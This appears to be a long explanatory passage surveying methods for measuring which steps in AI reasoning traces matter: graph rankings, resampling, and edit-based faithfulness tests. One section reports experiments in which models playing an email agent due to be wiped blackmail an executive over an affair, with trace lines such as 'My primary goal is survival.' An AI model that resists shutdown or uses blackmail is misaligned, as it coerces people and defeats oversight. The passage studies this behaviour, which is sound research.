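A ranking rule is more likely to work for many models if their traces have similar structures. Lee and colleagues compared models by counting combinations of two nodes and the edge between them, such as a reasoning node with a verify edge to a planning node. They measured the distance between the resulting distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The divergence was 0.083 between two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.010 between their reasoning counterparts, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The kind of question made more difference than the model, and mathematics, science and debating questions formed separate clusters.

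Other evidence suggests larger differences between models. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify, from the shape of the reasoning tree alone, which of two models had solved a mathematics problem. It distinguished a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 from Grok 3 mini 93.2% of the time, and from DeepSeek-R1 itself 67.9% of the time. The Grok result may be partly an artefact, because the team used a longer list of cue phrases to split Grok's traces. The two studies would also be consistent if models make the same kinds of moves in similar proportions but arrange them differently.

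### Predicting correct answers from shape

Both LCoT2Tree and CoT2Graph use a graph neural network to predict whether a trace's answer is correct. The network repeatedly updates its description of each node using the nodes connected to it, then combines these descriptions into one prediction. Both networks receive features such as each node's position and number of connections, but none of the trace's text.

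Jiang and colleagues tested five reasoning models on four sets of problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. Depending on the model, the trees gave an average accuracy of 71% to 77%, and the length of the trace alone gave 67% to 72%. The gain reached 15 points on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, but was close to zero for DeepSeek-R1 on coding problems. Banfi and colleagues compared the two methods on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

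| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The shape of a trace carries information about its answer, but the connections between steps seem to add only a little. A version of CoT2Graph that averaged node and edge features, without passing information between connected nodes, still reached 68.4% on the 7B Qwen model's traces. Banfi and colleagues also used the predictions to pick one of five answers to each MMLU-Pro question, which raised accuracy from 43.2% to 54.5%.

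None of this shows that a trace's shape causes its answer to be right or wrong. A hard question may cause a model both to branch into many approaches and to answer wrongly. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) controlled for question difficulty by sampling 16 traces per question and comparing only traces for the same question. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw a graph of each trace and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. Traces with a smaller share of these steps were more often correct, for all ten models and in both mathematics and science.

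That comparison rules out the question's difficulty as the explanation, but other common causes remain possible. For example, misreading the question early on could cause a model both to abandon several attempts and to answer wrongly. Feng and colleagues also sampled 64 traces per problem and selected the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy by up to 10% on a mathematics competition. They present this as causal evidence, but selecting among finished traces changes none of them, so the result is better seen as further evidence that the share of abandoned steps predicts accuracy. In their other experiment, they changed the text by deleting failed branches from traces that had led to wrong answers, and accuracy rose substantially.

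Predicting a trace's outcome also doesn't identify the steps responsible for it. Banfi and colleagues tried to find those steps with GNNExplainer, which looks for a small set of nodes sufficient to preserve the network's prediction. When the network correctly predicted a right answer, these nodes were mostly in the first 20–25% of the trace, where the language model set up the problem and planned. When the network correctly predicted a wrong answer, they were closer to the middle. Banfi and colleagues note that this explains the network's predictions, not the language model that wrote the trace.

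### From a graph to a ranking

The most direct way to find important steps in a graph is to follow the edges backwards from the final conclusion to all its ancestors. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) formalize this rule in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. For each step Aᵢ, they choose a minimal set of supporting steps, σ(Aᵢ), that is enough to derive Aᵢ when combined with the question *q*. They call steps with a path to the answer "answer-reaching" and the rest "off-path".

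Liu and colleagues also measure how far the model's predictions follow this graph. They use mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that earlier steps provide about Aᵢ splits into two parts:

I(Aᵢ; all earlier steps | q) = I(Aᵢ; σ(Aᵢ) | q) + I(Aᵢ; other earlier steps | q, σ(Aᵢ))

The first part comes from the steps the graph shows as support. The second is what the other earlier steps add once the supporting steps are known, and no edge in the graph represents it. If the second part is large, a step may influence the answer without being an ancestor of it. The rule can also miss backup derivations. In the 99² + 99 + 1 example, either derivation of 9,900 is enough to support the answer, so a minimal set includes one and leaves the other off the path.

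Two simpler rules are to count each node's outgoing edges and to rank nodes by type. The table applies all three rules to the illustration, with sentence 41 as the final conclusion. Here a sentence counts as an ancestor only if a path of infer and execute edges connects it to sentence 41.

| Sentence | Content | Node type | Ancestor of 41 | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 × 4 = 20 bits | Reasoning | No | 2 |
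| 11 | The answer is 20 | Conclusion | No | 3 |
| 12 | Plans a check | Planning | No | 1 |
| 13 | Proposes converting to decimal | Planning | Yes | 1 |
| 19 | Writes out the powers of 16 | Reasoning | Yes | 1 |
| 32 | Reaches 419,430 | Reasoning | Yes | 1 |
| 41 | The number has 19 bits | Conclusion | Starting point | 2 |
| 44 | There is a discrepancy | Reflection | No | 0 |
| 66 | Leading zeros are not counted | Reasoning | No | 0 |

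The ancestor rule selects sentence 13, which tied for last place in the RST ranking, but this depends on which edges we follow. If we follow only infer edges, sentence 13 drops out because it states a plan rather than a premise. If we follow every type of edge, the rule also selects sentences 8 and 11, although they contain the wrong answer, 20. They arguably belong, since the model would have had nothing to check without that answer. In a long trace, however, following every edge could make most of the steps ancestors. The selection also depends on which sentence we start from. Sentence 66 comes after 41 and so can't be its ancestor, but it might be an ancestor of a later statement of the same answer.

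Sentence 11, the rejected answer, has the most outgoing edges. Some of these edges exist because *ReasoningFlow* connects each conclusion to every earlier conclusion about the same question, so an early answer gains an edge each time the model answers again. Early steps would have an advantage even without this rule, because edges run only forwards and the last steps have few nodes left to connect to.

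Ranking by type, with planning first, ties sentences 12 and 13 for first place. It uses only the node labels, which models assign more reliably than edges, though these can be wrong too. For example, GPT-4o labelled sentence 66 as plan generation, even though it gives an explanation. In resampling experiments by Bogdan and colleagues, sentences that plan or express uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance on average than those that calculate or recall facts, which is a reason to rank plans above calculations. But when they made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations produced the largest shifts, so the right order of types depends on how we measure a step's effect.

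## Measuring a step by resampling what follows

Resampling tests a step by having the model regenerate the rest of the trace many times and comparing the outcomes. An early form of the method works on single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through one GPT-3.5 response token by token. At each position, they listed up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then used a statistical model to look for places where the distribution of final answers changed abruptly.

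Some of these places are easy to explain. In a question that involved an actress born on June 19, 1972, the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the response named that actress as Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. After that, nearly all the resampled answers were Mia Sara. Other places are odd, such as one in an arithmetic problem where the most common answer was $3,528 if an opening parenthesis followed the words "weekly consumption" and $504 if the word "by" did. Neither answer is right. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one such fork in 27% of responses to primary-school word problems, in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and in none of the responses about coin flips.

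Reasoning models write much longer texts than GPT-3.5 did, and a model that makes an early mistake in a long trace has more room to correct it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept the idea of resampling but applied it to sentences instead of tokens.

### The procedure for one sentence

Take a trace with sentences S₁, S₂ and so on. To measure sentence Sᵢ:

1. Cut the trace just before Sᵢ, keeping the question and all earlier sentences.
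2. Sample 100 continuations. Each begins with a replacement sentence, Tᵢ, and runs to a final answer.
3. Compare each Tᵢ with Sᵢ, and keep only the continuations whose replacement differs in meaning.
4. Cut the trace just after Sᵢ and sample 100 continuations that all keep it.
5. Count the answers in both sets and compute the KL divergence between them.

The continuations from step 4 can be reused in step 2 for the next sentence, so each position in a trace needs only one set.

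Step 3 relies on an embedding model, a small network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Bogdan and colleagues count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between originals and replacements in their data. About half of all replacements therefore count as different, which leaves roughly 50 usable rollouts for an average sentence, though the number varies a lot between sentences.

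Let Pᵢ be the distribution of answers in rollouts that keep everything up to and including Sᵢ. Let Fᵢ be the distribution when the model has to answer immediately after Sᵢ, without writing any more reasoning. The three scores for a sentence are then:

Forced-answer importance = D(Fᵢ₋₁ ‖ Fᵢ)

Resampling importance = D(Pᵢ₋₁ ‖ Pᵢ)

Counterfactual importance = D(Pᵢ₋₁ given Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ ‖ Pᵢ)

The sign ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Resampling importance omits step 3 and uses all replacements, including those that only reword the original sentence.

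The same rollouts also show how one sentence affects a later one, Sⱼ:

Effect of Sᵢ on Sⱼ = (share of rollouts with Sᵢ that contain a match for Sⱼ) − (share of rollouts cut before Sᵢ that contain a match for Sⱼ)

A match is a sentence with a similarity of at least 0.8 to Sⱼ. In one trace that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Sentence 63 gives the difference as 187 − 98 = 89. The right answer is 90, because the model missed a 4 in the units place. Sentence 64, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference," raises the probability of the next sentence, a proposal to go through each step again, by 0.32. Sentence 39, which adds up the 4s incorrectly, lowers the probability of a late recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22.

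### A worked example

Suppose a problem has one right answer and one common wrong answer. With a certain sentence in place, 80% of rollouts are right. When the model writes something different there, 45% are right. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is:

0.45 × ln(0.45/0.80) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.20) ≈ −0.26 + 0.56 = 0.30

The unit is the nat, which simply means that the formula uses natural logarithms.

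Now suppose that 70% of the replacements say the same thing as the original sentence. Without the filter in step 3, the rollouts cut before the sentence include these repeats, so 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 45% = 69.5% of them are right. The resampling importance is then 0.03, a tenth of the filtered score, although the sentence matters as much as before. The unfiltered score therefore seems to underestimate sentences whose content the model usually repeats, because each repeat makes the two sets of rollouts more alike, although Bogdan and colleagues write that it may overestimate them.

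Even with filtering, KL divergence can be high when a sentence changes only which wrong answer the model gives. Suppose half the rollouts are right with or without the sentence, but the sentence changes the usual wrong answer from 21 to 20. The score will be high, although the chance of a right answer is the same. For this reason, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple difference called the advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. It is the probability of a chosen answer with the step, minus the probability of the same answer in all rollouts cut before the step. The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the original trace reached. In the earlier example, the sentence's advantage for the right answer is 80 − 69.5, or about 11 percentage points. Unlike a divergence, the advantage would be negative if the sentence led the model away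 from that answer.

The advantage has no filter either, so it too will be small for any step the model was going to write anyway. Du and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and gets it right from any point in the trace. The step that computes one part of the expression is necessary, and the model might fail if it wrote something else there, but the step has no advantage because the model was always going to write it.

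### Sampling error and zero counts

Percentages from 100 rollouts are estimates, and the filter makes some of them less precise. The table continues the example, with 100 rollouts that keep the sentence and a varying number of usable replacements. The last column shows the average score that noise alone would give a sentence with no effect, assuming there are two answers and neither is rare.

| Usable replacements | Standard error of the 45% | Standard error of the 0.30 | Average score with no effect |
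|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 7 points | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 16 points | 0.26 | 0.055 |

With 50 usable replacements, a rough 95% interval around 0.30 runs from 0.02 to 0.58. The sentence in the example almost certainly matters, because a difference of 35 points is more than four times its standard error, but the score gives little information about how much it matters. The last column isn't zero because a divergence can't be negative, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. The noise is larger when there are more possible answers.

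Zero counts cause a different problem, because they can make the divergence infinite. Suppose the answer 20 appears in 3 of 100 rollouts without a sentence and in none of the 100 with it. The formula then divides by zero. Adding a small amount to the counts avoids this, but the score depends heavily on the amount. Adding half a rollout to each count gives a score of 0.04. Replacing the zero with a probability of one in a billion gives 0.49, which would rank this sentence above the one in the example that changed the answer in 35% of cases. The sentence may even have no effect, since a true rate of up to about 3% is compatible with seeing no 20s in 100 rollouts.

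Du and colleagues calculated that, with a base rate of 50%, comparing two sets of 50 rollouts will detect a change of 28 percentage points 80% of the time. By the same formula, detecting a change of 20 points takes 100 rollouts per set, and detecting a change of 10 points takes about 392.

Long traces make this worse because they involve more comparisons. Testing each of 144 sentences at the usual 5% level would produce about seven false alarms in a trace where no sentence mattered. False alarms also tend to come in pairs, because neighbouring sentences share a set of rollouts. If that set happens to contain too many right answers, the sentence before it seems to help and the one after it seems to hurt.

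A better approach is to analyze the whole series of estimates together. Du and colleagues assume that the probability of reaching an answer stays level for a while and then jumps, and they use an algorithm to find the jumps. A level stretch of 25 steps with 50 rollouts each provides 1,250 rollouts to compare with the next stretch. In simulations, this method placed 73–77% of 20-point jumps at exactly the right step, compared with 38–42% for separate tests of each step. It found false jumps in fewer than 0.04% of flat traces, compared with 14–25% for the separate tests. The method is less suited to gradual changes. When the simulated probability rose steadily over five steps, it attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time.

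### What it costs

The average trace in the study by Bogdan and colleagues has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A rollout from a typical position rewrites about half of the trace, or 2,104 tokens. If the new continuations are about as long as the text they replace, 100 rollouts at each of the 144 positions take about 30 million tokens, the equivalent of 7,200 complete traces. This total grows with the square of the trace's length, because a trace twice as long has about twice as many positions and each rollout has twice as much left to write. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens for each of their much shorter responses. Forced answers take far fewer tokens, since the model writes only the answer.

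Researchers have found some ways to use fewer rollouts. In a study of how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues sampled only one rollout per sentence, but used 500 traces per version of each résumé and averaged over groups of similar sentences. This gives reliable estimates for a kind of sentence, but not for individual sentences. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) proposes small classifiers that predict a sentence's importance from the model's internal activations. These must be trained on resampling results, but could then be used on new traces without any rollouts.

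### Plans under one measure, calculations under the other

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model that wrote the 66666 trace. They used 20 traces from ten problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, with one trace per problem that reached the right answer and one that didn't. In these traces, plans and expressions of uncertainty rank above calculations under resampling and below them under forced answers, which is the reversal mentioned earlier.

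In the 66666 trace, for example, the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, 19 bits, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model commits to 5 × 4 = 20. The share jumps at sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal, and no other sentence in the trace has higher counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for sentence 13. The near-copy that also proposes a decimal conversion and "Let me try converting the number step by step" both led to the right answer. A remark about thinking the conversion through and two attempts to convert the digits straight to binary led to wrong answers. Writing each 6 as 0110 gives 20 binary digits, so the model reaches 19 that way only if it drops the leading zero.

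If the model has to answer right after sentence 13, however, it is never correct. At that point the trace contains a calculation that gives 20 and a plan to try something else, which the model has no chance to carry out. Forced answers can improve only once the trace contains a result to base them on, such as the decimal value or 19 itself. The forced-answer method therefore assigns importance to the sentences that complete a calculation, and resampling to the one that started it. By the time the model writes sentence 41, where 19 first appears, it has already done most of the work that leads there, so a replacement sentence would probably reach the same number.

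Both scores are valid, but forced-answer importance measures what a sentence adds to the information the model can use immediately, while counterfactual importance measures how the sentence affects the model's eventual answer. The second is closer to what people usually mean when they ask which step was responsible. In the 66666 trace, it also distinguishes sentence 13 from the other three sentences that could be said to have produced the 19.

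### How far the pattern holds

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same ten problems with a different model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and found the same pattern. But both models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and ten problems from a single source are a small sample.

Du and colleagues got different results with Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model that can run with or without an extended reasoning mode. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changes the probability of the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of all steps were consequential with the reasoning mode off, and even fewer with it on. In traces that ended in a right answer, the steps most often consequential were calculations and expressions of uncertainty with the mode on, and expressions of uncertainty and self-checks with it off. In traces that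 ended in a wrong answer, the statement of the final answer was most often consequential, which suggests that the model often makes up an answer at the very end instead of working towards one.

Uncertainty ranks high in both studies, but calculations rank high only in the one by Du and colleagues, and plans only in the one by Bogdan and colleagues. A model with 1.7 billion parameters probably makes more arithmetic mistakes, which would make its calculations turning points. The studies also measure different things. Bogdan and colleagues average the scores of all sentences of a type, after removing replacements that mean the same as the original. Du and colleagues count how often a step passes a threshold, keep all the replacements, and use paragraphs as their steps. Running both analyses on the same traces would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

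Which sentences matter most also depends on the subject. *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a small replication posted on the forum LessWrong, adapted the code of Bogdan and colleagues to legal cases in which a model decides whether someone is guilty. The sentences most likely to change the verdict were those that recalled facts. This makes sense because a verdict depends on which facts the model considers, whereas a mathematics problem mostly fixes the facts and leaves the choice of method open. A rule such as "plans matter most" may therefore describe mathematics problems better than reasoning in general.

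### Ideas that come back

All of these scores come from replacing a sentence at one point in the trace, so they can miss the effect of an idea that the model brings up again later. The model is likely to do this because the question and the earlier sentences, which prompted the idea, stay the same. If an idea has an independent 20% chance of appearing in each of the next ten sentences, the chance that it appears in at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

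Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing the idea every time it returns. They cut the trace before the target sentence, let the model continue, and find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the target. If the similarity is above a threshold, they cut the trace again at that sentence and repeat. They stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough, or when they reach a set limit. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. For example, if an idea returns at sentence 27 after the first cut, returns at sentence 41 after the second, and stays away after the third, removing it took three rounds. The published pseudocode counts only the two returns, so its scores are lower by one.

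The rollouts from which the idea has disappeared give a new score, called counterfactual++ importance:

Counterfactual++ importance = D(P′ given Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i ‖ Pᵢ)

Here P′ is the distribution of answers after resampling. The condition requires that neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles Sᵢ, whereas ordinary counterfactual importance requires this only of the replacement.

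A drawback of the stricter condition is that it selects rollouts by what happens in them later. Suppose the target sentence is a plan to send a threatening email. A rollout that ends with such an email almost certainly states the plan somewhere, so the rollouts that never state it will mostly be ones in which the model did something else. The score will be high partly because the plan and the action are nearly the same thing. Fewer rollouts also qualify when an idea is resilient, so the scores for resilient ideas, which matter most, may be the noisiest.

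### Does self-preservation drive blackmail?

Macar and colleagues used these measures on a test they adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. The test has attracted attention because models in it seem to act out of a wish to survive. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that the new head of technology, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., seven minutes after the session starts. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair, and their traces often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." If such sentences drive the blackmail, removing them should make it less common.

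The experiment covered four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, the team collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. GPT-4.1-mini labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

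Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every type of sentence, as we would expect if the model restores whatever the researchers remove. The other two measures differed between types. Self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher, and Macar and colleagues write in their conference abstract that these sentences were hard to remove but had large effects once removed. In slides from March 2026, they add that sentences identifying leverage, such as those about the affair, also scored higher on both measures.

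The team concludes that self-preservation statements look more like after-the-fact rationalizations than causes of the blackmail. They also inserted such statements into traces, which had almost no effect on how often the model blackmailed.

Scores of 0.001 to 0.003 are too small to read as measurements of a tiny effect. Two samples of 100 from the same evenly split distribution would typically differ by more than that by chance. Averages this low suggest that the outcomes were already nearly settled at many of these sentences, or that the calculation smoothed out small differences. If the outcomes were settled, no sentence at those points could have had much effect. The comparison with planning sentences is stronger evidence than the scores themselves, although the measure favours plans, as explained above.

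Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't consider it definitive. Their method uses only text, and a model could represent a goal internally even if the sentence stating it has no effect. They still think the result is informative, because models tend to write down goals and conclusions when a situation is too complex to handle otherwise. They also note that they studied a specific scenario and that the result for self-preservation might differ in others.

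The prompt also includes an instruction to analyse what the model's situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals" before choosing a strategy. Every rollout contains that instruction and the emails about the wipe, so a sentence about survival may have no effect because the prompt has already supplied the motive. The experiment shows that writing the sentence makes little difference, but researchers would have to change the prompt as well to find out whether the motive does.

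### When the scores mislead

A poor similarity threshold is the easiest problem to miss. Sentence embeddings mainly capture general meaning and often place "The answer is 19 bits" very close to "The answer is 20 bits", so the filter may throw out exactly the replacements that matter. It can also let through a short paraphrase of a long sentence. Bogdan and colleagues and Macar and colleagues use the median as the threshold, which ensures that enough replacements pass but has no particular connection to the point where the meaning changes. A threshold is suspect if moving it slightly changes the ranking, or if paraphrases of the original sentence pass the filter. Checking for paraphrases takes only a few minutes of reading.

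Scores also fall to zero once the answer is settled. In the 66666 trace, every rollout from sentence 74 onwards is right, so the later sentences all score zero. When scores stay near zero over many sentences and almost all rollouts give the same answer, resampling can't show whether the model needed the reasoning. This affects whole traces when the problems are easy for the model. Du and colleagues found that with the reasoning mode of Qwen3-1.7B turned on, a right answer was more likely than not at every step in 61% of traces, up from 24% with it off. As models improve, researchers will need harder problems to get any signal from resampling.

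Too little variation in the replacements looks similar but has a different cause. After "6 × 4096 =", nearly every rollout will continue with 24576, so hardly any replacements will pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten usable replacements. Those few may also be unrepresentative. If only 3 rollouts in 100 differ, and they differ because of a rare mistake, the score reflects the effect of that mistake more than the value of the ordinary sentence. Calculations have this problem more often than plans because resampling a calculation usually produces the same one again. However, noise from small samples pushes scores up, so it would tend to make calculations look more important, and it can't easily explain why plans rank above them. Reporting the number of usable replacements next to each score would let readers judge how reliable the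 score is.

Position is harder to separate from importance. An early sentence has more chances to change the outcome because most of the trace comes after it, and different types of sentence appear in different places. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, sentences that set up the problem come about a tenth of the way through and have fairly high counterfactual importance. Self-checks are mostly in the second half and score lower, and statements of the final answer come about nine-tenths of the way through and score lowest. If scores decline steadily along a trace whatever the sentences do, a ranking by type may largely reflect position. Comparing plans with calculations from the same part of the same trace would remove most of this effect.

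## Editing, removing and corrupting steps

Researchers can also test a step by editing the text themselves. They delete a sentence, put a wrong number in it, or insert a new sentence, then check whether the answer changes. Each check can take a single call to the model instead of a hundred rollouts. But the model might never have written the edited trace itself, and it may respond to that trace differently than to its own text.

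### The first tests

In an early experiment, described in *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, Leo Gao (2023) had GPT-4 solve GSM8K arithmetic problems, changed one random number in each correct solution by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the model followed its own working, the error should almost always have reached the answer. GPT-4 still gave the right answer 68% of the time, and the less capable GPT-3.5 did so 33% of the time. GPT-4's rate was still 65% on problems that it got wrong when it answered without any working, which suggests that it didn't recover only on problems where it had no need of the working. A comment under the post suggests that the model may take the wrong number for a typo and carry on with the number it expected, as people often do.

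A few months later, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) set out four tests, each meant to rule out one way a trace could misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The tests used a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and the traces averaged only four sentences.

| Test | What they did | What they wanted to rule out | Result |
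|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the trace after each sentence and asked for an answer | The answer was fixed before the reasoning | Reasoning changed over 60% of answers on algebra problems, but under 10% on three science sets |
| Adding mistakes | Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue | The same | Nearly the same ranking of tasks |
| Filler tokens | Replaced the trace with dots | The model uses the extra text only as time to compute | Dots did not improve accuracy |
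| Paraphrasing | Reworded the start of the trace and let the model continue | The wording carries a hidden code | Accuracy stayed about the same |

For the first two tests, they scored each task by roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where they intervened. The algebra problems scored 0.44 for early answering and 0.52 for added mistakes, while the easiest science set scored 0.02 and 0.07. The model got 96% of those science questions right without a trace, so a trace could add little. Model size also affected how much the trace mattered. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one.

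Later researchers kept the tests but sometimes changed what the tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Three dots allow almost no extra computation, so this version can't detect hidden computation. It tests whether the model needs the trace, as early answering does when the trace is cut before its first sentence. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies the tests across languages and proposes that traces are more faithful in languages with less training text and other resources. This would fit the results on size if models find the same questions harder in those languages.

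Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to check how the model reached its answers, so passing all four tests doesn't prove that a trace is faithful. Their scores also describe whole traces, so researchers have to change one step at a time to find the load-bearing ones.

### Three ways to change a step

Deleting a step tests whether the model can still reach the answer from the rest of the trace. Showing the model only that step tests whether the step is enough by itself. Putting an error in the step tests whether the model follows it.

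In the short trace for 99² + 99 + 1, the first two lines each derive 9,900, so either is enough. If researchers change the first line's result to 9,800, the model must continue with either 9,800 or 9,900, or recalculate.

The result also depends on whether researchers keep the later text. If they keep the second line, the model can use it to recover from the error. If they cut the trace after the first line and let the model continue, it has to detect the error without that help. In either case, the question is usually still in the context, so the model may reach the same answer by solving the problem again.

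### Whether a model follows a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use a method they call continuation-based causal testing:

1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly in at least three written steps.
2. Corrupt one step, either a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through.
3. Delete everything after that step.
4. Let the model continue until it reaches an answer.
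5. Compare the new answer with the original and classify what happened.

Suppose a step says that someone with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8, and the edit changes this to 7 more and 12. If the model continues with 8 and doesn't mention the change, the outcome is silent bypass. If it points out that the problem says 3, the outcome is self-correction. If it continues with 12 and gets the answer wrong, the outcome is error propagation.

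Jia and Mu collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and fewer from each of two other models. The questions came from GSM8K, from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows how often errors propagated, with the model's normal accuracy in parentheses.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
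|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on tasks the model found harder. But the GSM8K edits changed numbers or operators, while edits on the other tasks changed the argument, for example by asserting a wrong answer or reversing a conclusion. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of edit type, Jia and Mu tested Gemma on the missing combinations of the two, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard counterpart to GSM8K.

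| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Changed argument | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Propagation is higher on the harder task for both types of edit. The type of edit also matters a great deal on the harder task, where the two types' rates differ by 46 percentage points. In Jia and Mu's regression, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for only 0.8%. These figures understate the importance of the type, partly because the regression's hardest level contains only number edits, so the effects of difficulty and type can't be separated at that level.

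The comparison within MMLU is cleaner, since its subjects share a format and received the same kinds of edit. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, although the second figure comes from only 54 continuations. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, as adding 1 to a number misled Gemma about as often as more than doubling it.

The labels are less reliable than the number of continuations suggests. Jia and Mu counted wrong final answers as error propagation and used a language model to judge many of the remaining cases. When they reworded the judge's instructions, the share of those cases labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The propagation rate stayed the same, but only because the judge never relabelled wrong answers. Two people labelled 500 continuations, including a small random sample. In that sample, they found propagation in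 none of the GSM8K cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases. The automatic labels gave 44% for the same BIG-Bench Hard cases because the scoring software had marked some right answers as wrong. The human labels put the three datasets in the same order, but the true rate on BIG-Bench Hard is probably well below 40.9%.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning-trained model, was an exception. It had the lowest accuracy on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard but rarely followed an error. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work. However, they edited the numbered solution that the model writes after its long reasoning, not the reasoning itself. If the model could still see its unedited reasoning, it could have copied the correct result from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the model would respond to an error in the middle of that reasoning.

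### Deleting steps and showing them alone

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including GSM8K and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. They asked each model to reason in steps, then gave it back the question with one sentence of the reasoning missing, or with only one sentence left. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that reproduce the answer alone. They combine the two into a score:

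Step-Level Reasoning Capacity = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If two of six sentences are necessary and one is sufficient, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. The table gives the results for some of the models.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
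| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models write decorative explanations, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks leads models such as o4-mini to use their steps. In a third pattern, which they call scaffolding, reasoning helps but no particular step matters. Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of GSM8K problems right with written reasoning and 2% without it, but deleting a step almost never changed its answer.

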